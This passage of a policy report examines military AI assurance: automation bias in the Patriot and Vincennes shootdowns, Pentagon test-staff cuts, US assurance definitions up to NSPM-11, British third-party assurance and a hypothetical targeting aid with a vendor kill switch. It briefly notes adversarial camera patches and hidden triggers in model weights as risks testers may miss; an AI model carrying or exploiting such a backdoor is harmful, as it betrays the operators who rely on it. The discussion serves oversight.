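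Explanations of a model's output are useful only if they help the operator decide when the model is wrong. Highlighting the gun barrel in an image might do that, but a fluent account of why the vehicle is a tank might only make a wrong label more persuasive. The CDAO asks testers to measure how explanations affect decisions, though the Department of Defense guidebook notes that no off-the-shelf measure exists for this.

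### Automation bias and the Patriot shootdowns

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita of CSET traced it to users, technical design and organizations. They used Tesla drivers to illustrate the role of users, and Airbus's and Boeing's different approaches to cockpit design to illustrate the role of technical design. For organizations, they compared the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, two air-defense systems that can detect, track and engage targets with little human help. The two services taught their crews to use these systems differently.

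During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft that had been mistaken for missiles. On March 23, a battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the jet's identification signal did not register. The British inquiry found that the classification rules were too broad and that the battery lacked the communications that would have given it a wider picture of the sky. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. On April 2, Patriot missiles killed a US Navy pilot, Nathan White, whose F/A-18 had been mistaken for a ballistic missile.

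A person was formally in control in these engagements, but that control does little good if the person has no independent information and no practice in doubting the display. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005, described its operating method as largely automatic, and called for more human oversight. It also noted that some 60 Patriot units operated while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, giving the system millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. The calculation in "Driving to Safety" applies here too. If the system misclassified only one observation in a million, several dangerous errors would be likely during the war, but a test program of a few thousand observations would probably have seen none.

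Kahn and colleagues contrasted the Patriot crews with Navy crews on Aegis ships. Aegis commanders set the rules for automatic action to suit the mission, and crews train to understand what the system will do under those rules. Humans normally control the system, but more automation is available when a large attack leaves no time for that. The comparison supports the idea that training and doctrine can change how safely people use similar technology, but it can't isolate their effect because the conditions also differed. Patriot crews in 2003 faced missiles on a crowded battlefield with poor communications, and ships have larger crews and different sensors.

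Keeping people in charge does not always prevent disasters. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members, who were in a gun battle with Iranian boats and expected an attack, reported that it was descending toward them. The crew acted on this mistaken belief without having decided to distrust the system. The Patriot crew needed to question their system's classification, but the Vincennes crew needed to give more weight to Aegis's altitude data, so a general instruction to trust AI less, or more, would have helped only one of them.

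Operators need training that covers the model's failures. They should see it miss a tank in snow and mistake a truck for a tank before either happens on a mission. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025), by Probasco, Toner and colleagues at CSET, recommends that the military train and qualify users of software that advises commanders, and repeatedly recertify these systems as the software and the conditions change. As with TaxiNet, retraining can improve a model's average performance and still make it worse in some situations, so an operator's well-founded trust in the old version can be misplaced after an update.

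Run-time monitors can help by warning operators that conditions have moved outside the tested range. Operators also need calibrated trust in those warnings. If a monitor gives false alarms every few minutes, operators will learn to dismiss its warnings, including the correct ones.

### Speed, staff and the cost of waiting

The Pentagon has been reducing some of the staff who oversee this testing. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation to eliminate functions not required by law and cut its civilian workforce. His memorandum limited the office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive, about half its previous staff of 94. The cut left fewer independent officials to approve test plans and challenge the results, though the military services still run most tests themselves. In November 2025, another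 memorandum directed the department to reduce test oversight and streamline requirements.

The department argues that delay also leads to deaths and lost capability. If a model that detects incoming drones spends two extra years awaiting approval, troops face those drones without it. GAO calculated in 2025 that the expected time for 79 major weapons programs to deliver their first capability averaged about 12 years, up from 10 years in 2019. Software that took that long would be obsolete by the time it was delivered. The CDAO says it takes "calculated risks" to deliver technology in successive versions. Early use can also reveal problems that testing on a range would miss.

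Testing probably does not explain most of those 12 years, though. GAO found that programs often blame delays on problems discovered in tests, when the underlying cause was an unrealistic plan. Skipping the tests would leave those problems for soldiers to discover. GAO's remedy was to involve testers earlier and test in repeated cycles, which could make programs both faster and better tested. That requires enough testers to join programs at the start and stay after delivery, and someone must also assess the risks before officials decide to accept them.

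The CDAO has had trouble filling such roles. Its Responsible AI Division is supposed to speed adoption by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office had filled only three of ten authorized positions by February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI remained incomplete.

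A council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Air Force officials told GAO that they had struggled to learn from other organizations' practices while setting up their own oversight. The council has resumed, but GAO warned that it could lapse again because it has no charter. These findings concern coordination and guidance, and seven empty posts don't prove that any particular weapon went untested. Nine of the ten military organizations GAO surveyed had created oversight bodies or started to, though the sample was too small to represent the whole department.

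The reorganization began in August 2025, when the department had the CDAO report to its research and engineering chief instead of the deputy secretary. Some analysts feared that the move would bury the office's work. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it had helped the office move "much more quickly". Both accounts may be right, because an office can deliver faster and still have too few staff for oversight. The January 2026 AI strategy added to the pressure for speed.

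Congress has pushed for more capacity to evaluate AI. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 told the department to form a team from several of its offices by June 2026 to assess AI models, and to produce a common assessment framework a year later. It also ordered a task force on sandboxes, separate computing environments where personnel can try out AI. The department also needs people to do the testing, but GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that it couldn't fully identify its AI workforce or the positions that need AI skills, which makes it hard to know how many testers it lacks.

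As of early December 2026, the most recent change is the department's response to the October report. It agreed to issue a charter for the council and address the division's staffing needs, but it still has to follow through, and GAO's earlier recommendations on the AI workforce were still open in May. Demand for testing is likely to rise, since Hegseth announced plans on September 30 for a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer.

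Additional staff would still need access to what they are testing. An Air Force response to GAO's survey criticized the lack of transparency about the data, algorithms or characteristics of companies' proprietary models. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that standard contract language on "data" may not cover the images used to train and test a model, and that language on "software" may not cover the model. If the contract for the tank finder leaves out the images and the model, government testers can count the tank finder's mistakes but may never learn that every tank in its training images stood in a desert.

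## Official US definitions compared with British usage

Since June 2026, the official US definition of assurance has covered contract terms, because a presidential memorandum added control over suppliers to it. The Pentagon's earlier definitions covered how well a system works, whether its use is ethical, and the grounds for believing either. Contract terms also determine what government testers may inspect.

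### The Pentagon's definitions of 2022 and 2025

The CDAO presented a definition of AI assurance in August 2022, during its first year. In *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities*, its testing chief, Elliott (2022), divided AI assurance into two parts, Responsible AI and test and evaluation. Together they should give people "justified confidence" that AI-enabled systems meet their requirements and support the mission through ethical action. Elliott included commanders, program managers, taxpayers and foreign allies among those people.

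Responsible AI belonged in the definition because a system can meet its requirements and still be unfit for the department to use. For example, a model that sorts job applications could reach its target accuracy while rejecting qualified women. That model would violate the principle that AI should be equitable, one of five ethical principles the department adopted in 2020. The others are that AI should be responsible, traceable, reliable and governable.

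In 2025, specialists from the CDAO, MITRE and Johns Hopkins University proposed a more exact definition in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. It defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence in the top-level claim that a system used within its defined scope will do what its users intended and create no unacceptable risks at any point in its life. Developers first split this claim into subclaims and plan how to support them, then test and improve the system until the reviewers accept the assurance case. After fielding, they monitor the system and reassess it at intervals and after major changes. As in DARPA's continual assurance, the confidence lasts only while its conditions hold.

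The framework calls for a single case because separate offices can each approve a system and miss a danger that falls outside their reviews. In its example, a cybersecurity team looks for familiar software flaws and a safety board inspects a robot's mechanical parts, but neither considers whether someone could make the robot move dangerously by placing a specially printed patch in front of its camera.

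The framework doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk. Developers set the criteria that reviewers use to judge the case, so two programs could follow the same steps and both call their systems assured despite very different failure rates. The framework is also a proposal, so program offices are free to ignore it.

### How the January 2026 strategy changed Responsible AI

According to GAO, the Pentagon expected under its 2022 plan for Responsible AI that trustworthy systems would overcome its personnel's hesitancy. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth issued a new AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), a name DoD has also used since September 2025. Under the heading of Responsible AI, the strategy bars models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and requires models without usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. Hegseth gave the CDAO 90 days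 to establish benchmarks for objectivity and the acquisition office 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services.

The rule on usage policies concerns what the supplier permits, not whether the model works, so a model could satisfy it and still mistake trucks for tanks. The strategy doesn't repeal the five ethical principles, but it orders the CDAO to align all existing AI guidance with the new directions.

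The strategy also treats testing partly as an obstacle. It lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers", and it creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Defense One (2026) reported that Responsible AI was one of the blockers, but the strategy's list doesn't include it. A separate section of the strategy redefines Responsible AI.

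In 2022, Elliott told his audience that "DoD does not need to be fastest" and should develop AI "fast enough and better". The 2026 strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a model's behavior matches what people intend. The strategy also directs the CDAO to arrange for new commercial models to reach the troops within 30 days of public release. Testers would have to finish within those 30 days, get access before the release, or rely on evidence from an older version.

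### The assurance pillar of NSPM-11

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5, 2026. It covers the intelligence agencies as well as DoD and makes assurance one of four pillars of national security AI policy, alongside adoption, adaptation and accountability. It directs agencies to "assure" that the AI they adopt has four properties by design and operates lawfully. This use of "assure" is closer to "make sure" than to "have justified confidence", although the memorandum also calls for testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

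| Property | Definition in NSPM-11, shortened | A possible check on software that finds tanks |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | Count the tanks it misses in clear daylight |
| Robustness | It maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside intended conditions | Repeat the count in snow and smoke |
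| Steerability | People can shape its internal behavior to pursue given objectives | Tell it to rank air-defense vehicles first, and see whether it does |
| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and outcomes and take corrective action | Have an operator halt it after a run of false alarms |

These definitions list properties but don't specify how much of each is enough. The reliability definition nearly matches the one in the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the standards agency NIST, but omits "for a given time interval". Elliott's slides had defined reliability as the probability that a system performs correctly for a specific length of time. A tester can check a claim of 99% reliability over ten hours, but a claim that a system will work "without failure", with no duration given, is either impossible to guarantee or too vague to test.

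The memorandum calls for robustness outside a system's intended conditions, which goes further than the 2025 framework, whose top-level claim applies only within the system's defined scope. Such robustness is valuable in war, but testers can't list all the conditions a system might face, and the memorandum doesn't specify what level of performance the system must maintain in them.

The part of the pillar about suppliers is new. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary has the capability to prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the approval exception covers only modification or disabling too. This would matter if an enemy captured a drone, because the government might want the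 vendor to be able to shut it down.

Evidence about a model's behavior can't establish who controls its supply. A model could make ten thousand correct detections even if its vendor can switch it off, and a model stored entirely on government computers may still be poor at finding tanks. To check for vendor control, engineers would have to find out where the model runs, who can send it updates, and whether it stops working when disconnected from the company's servers. A contract can forbid the vendor to use an off switch, but an adversary who breaks into the vendor's network might still use it.

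The clause followed a dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In contract talks in February 2026, Anthropic insisted on barring Claude from autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that such surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. Hegseth said only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI and declared the company a supply chain risk. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that the dispute was in federal court by September.

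Nguyen and Horowitz assess the memorandum in separate essays in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, argues that the dispute raised the questions of who controls a deployed system and what it may lawfully do. In his view, the supplier clause answers the first in the government's favor, but nobody has settled whether companies, the executive, the courts or Congress should decide the second.

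The memorandum requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against any of the four pillars, including when those companies work as subcontractors. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year, for instance for testing or urgent operations, but must report each one to the White House.

Frequent updates make the supplier clause harder to apply. If the CDAO receives a new model from a vendor every month, officials have to approve each material change. A more basic problem is that a vendor can always stop providing a model that runs on its own computers. Agencies could reduce that dependence by running the model themselves, or limit the damage from a cutoff by keeping a second supplier ready. The memorandum encourages using several suppliers.

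NSPM-11 also rescinded the Biden administration's AI memorandum and the guidance issued under it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that this discarded a framework of banned uses and minimum safety practices. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change in the policy, and his main doubt is whether the administration will carry it out. The disagreement is partly about the form of the rules. Both administrations wanted commanders to be accountable, but a list of banned uses restricts them more than a general duty to follow the law.

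### What the memorandum ordered, and what has appeared

The Pentagon was due to update its policy on autonomous weapons by September 3, 2026. The existing policy, *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023), contains guidelines for reducing the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) discussed the continuing disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means. No new version seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 directive apparently remains in force.

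Two other documents were due on October 3. One is a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance, including baseline security practices. The other is a set of standardized methods for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which could supply the thresholds that the memorandum lacks. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, the law firm Crowell & Moring expected such requirements to affect what agencies buy. It is unclear whether officials have finished either document. Both go through White House review before publication, and some of the testing methods may be classified.

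### Assurance as a British service

In Britain, assurance also means a service that companies can buy. In December 2021, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then a government advisory body, published a roadmap for an "AI assurance ecosystem" in which specialist firms would check AI systems much as auditors check accounts. The UK government's *Introduction to AI Assurance*, a 2024 guide for organizations, presents assurance as a way to measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems. The OECD notes that this can help organizations show that they comply with regulatory principles.

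techUK (2024), the trade association for British technology companies, explains that the guide applies the term "assurance" to processes, documents, products and whole organizations as well as to single systems. The techniques in the guide include bias audits, compliance audits and formal verification, the mathematical checking that Boeing and Collins used on their collision-avoidance network.

The word "communicate" is important because it means that assurance in the British sense is an activity, whatever the result. An auditor who measures a hiring model, finds it biased and reports this to the client has carried out assurance in that sense. Under the Pentagon framework, the same finding would leave the top-level claim unsupported and the system unassured.

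The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published on September 3, 2025, acknowledges that developers can assure their own systems. It focuses mainly on outside firms, as techUK's *Department for Science, Technology and Innovation Launches Trusted third-party AI Assurance roadmap* (2025) points out. The government hopes their work will increase confidence in AI and therefore its use. According to MLex's *UK publishes third-party AI assurance policy* (2025), it wants this market to grow from about £1 billion to almost £19 billion in ten years, which would require about 34% average annual growth.

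A market that grows so fast could attract poor auditors. *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), from the accountants' institute ICAEW, summarizes the three ways the roadmap considers for the government to control quality: having individual professionals certified, certifying the process they follow, or having their firms accredited. UKAS, the national accreditation body, is already developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. Such a certificate shows that a company has procedures for managing AI, but not how often a particular model fails in conditions such as snow.

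By June 2026, a consortium was working on these plans, with the computing institute BCS leading on professional standards. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* reports that investors now ask for assurance evidence before funding a company and that insurers consider it when deciding what to cover. techUK has an interest in describing strong demand, since its members sell these services. An outside firm has less reason than the developer to hide a fault, but it is not fully independent if the developer pays for the audit and can choose another auditor next year.

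| | US defense usage | UK government usage |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A system in a stated use and, since June 2026, the supplier's power over it | A system, process, product or organization |
| Evidence | Tests and analysis in an assurance case, plus contract terms and checks on supplier access | Measurements, audits, and certificates issued against standards |
| Provider | Developers, program offices and government testers | Developers and, increasingly, independent firms |
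| Audience | Commanders, operators and the officials who approve a system | Customers, investors, insurers, regulators and the public |
| Consequence | Approval, limits on use, or withdrawal, with loss of contracts for some suppliers | A report or certificate that others may use when they buy, invest or insure |

The British military's usage is closer to the American one. JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive of November 2024 on "dependable" AI, makes defense organizations responsible for managing the safety, legal and ethical risks of their AI throughout its life. They keep that responsibility even if a system has a commercial certificate. The two senses of assurance are still compatible, because a defense supplier could hire an outside firm to test a model and submit the firm's report as evidence in the assurance case.

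### A targeting aid with a remote switch

Suppose a vendor sells the Army software that marks enemy vehicles in drone video. In realistic trials, it finds 97% of them with few false alarms. The software contacts the vendor's server every 24 hours to renew its license and stops working if the server doesn't respond. The vendor can also refuse renewal.

Under the 2022 definition, the result depends on the Army's written requirements. If they cover accuracy but not operation without the vendor, the aid meets them, and nobody has to mention the switch. The 2025 framework is harder to satisfy because it defines harm to include damage to mission outcomes. Losing the aid during a battle counts as harm, so the license check is a hazard that the assurance case must address. Reviewers might still accept the risk if crews had a good backup.

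The supplier clause in NSPM-11 rules out the arrangement regardless of the 97% accuracy. The license check also creates a behavioral problem, because an enemy could disable the aid without the vendor's help by jamming communications for a day. Testers would not have seen this failure if they kept the drones connected throughout the trials. A British auditor could report both the accuracy and the license check and let the buyer decide what to do.

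An average failure rate hides the danger of every copy failing at once. Suppose 100 drones carry the aid, and each copy has an independent 2% chance of failing on a mission. The Army loses about two copies per mission on average, and the chance of losing ten or more is below one in ten thousand. Suppose instead that each mission has a 2% chance that the vendor's server goes down or the vendor refuses renewal. The average loss is still two copies, but the Army loses all 100 on two missions in 100 and none on the rest.

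The vendor could remove the license check and hand over the model. Engineers could then cut the network connection for a month and check whether the aid kept working. That test would reveal a dependence on the server, but it might miss a hidden trigger in the model's weights, and nobody yet knows how to rule out such triggers completely. After the handover, though, the vendor could no longer repair a security flaw overnight, and the Army would need its own staff to test and install the repair.

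### Have the terms become looser or more precise?

Khlaaf and West's *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI companies and AI safety organizations have replaced established safety terms and methods with poorly defined ones. Khlaaf also co-wrote the 2019 paper on assurance cases. In older safety-critical fields, such as nuclear power, engineers judge a system against an agreed limit on how often it may cause harm. Khlaaf and West argue that talk of an arms race and speculative catastrophes has let AI developers avoid such limits and made it easier to put unsafe models into military use.

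The wording of the 2026 documents partly fits that criticism. "Steerability" comes more from the vocabulary of AI developers than from safety engineering, and the January strategy accepts "imperfect alignment" without specifying how much is tolerable. The Pentagon's own safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, gives an example of a numerical limit. On its example scale, a mishap is "improbable" only if its probability during an item's life is below one in a million. Testers could try to show that a targeting aid meets that figure, and report if they can't.

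The criticism fits the 2025 framework less well, because the framework takes its terms for hazards and mishaps from that same standard and calls for evidence in the older engineering way. AI safety organizations also did not cause every loosening of the rules. Hegseth's strategy weakened testing requirements in the name of speed, whereas safety advocates have often asked for more testing. But the strategy does describe military AI as a race, and Khlaaf and West warned that this reasoning would lower the thresholds.

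Nguyen, by contrast, calls the NSPM-11 standard "precise". In the essays by Nguyen and Horowitz, he reads the four properties as a demand for AI that agencies test before deployment, monitor in use and can cut off when it goes wrong. He adds that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it. "Precise" fits the supplier clause best, since a vendor either can or can't disable the targeting aid. The memorandum sets no failure rate, duration or range of conditions for testing reliability and robustness. A short policy document can reasonably leave those figures to technical staff, but until they are set, two agencies could apply the same definition and reach opposite decisions about the same model.
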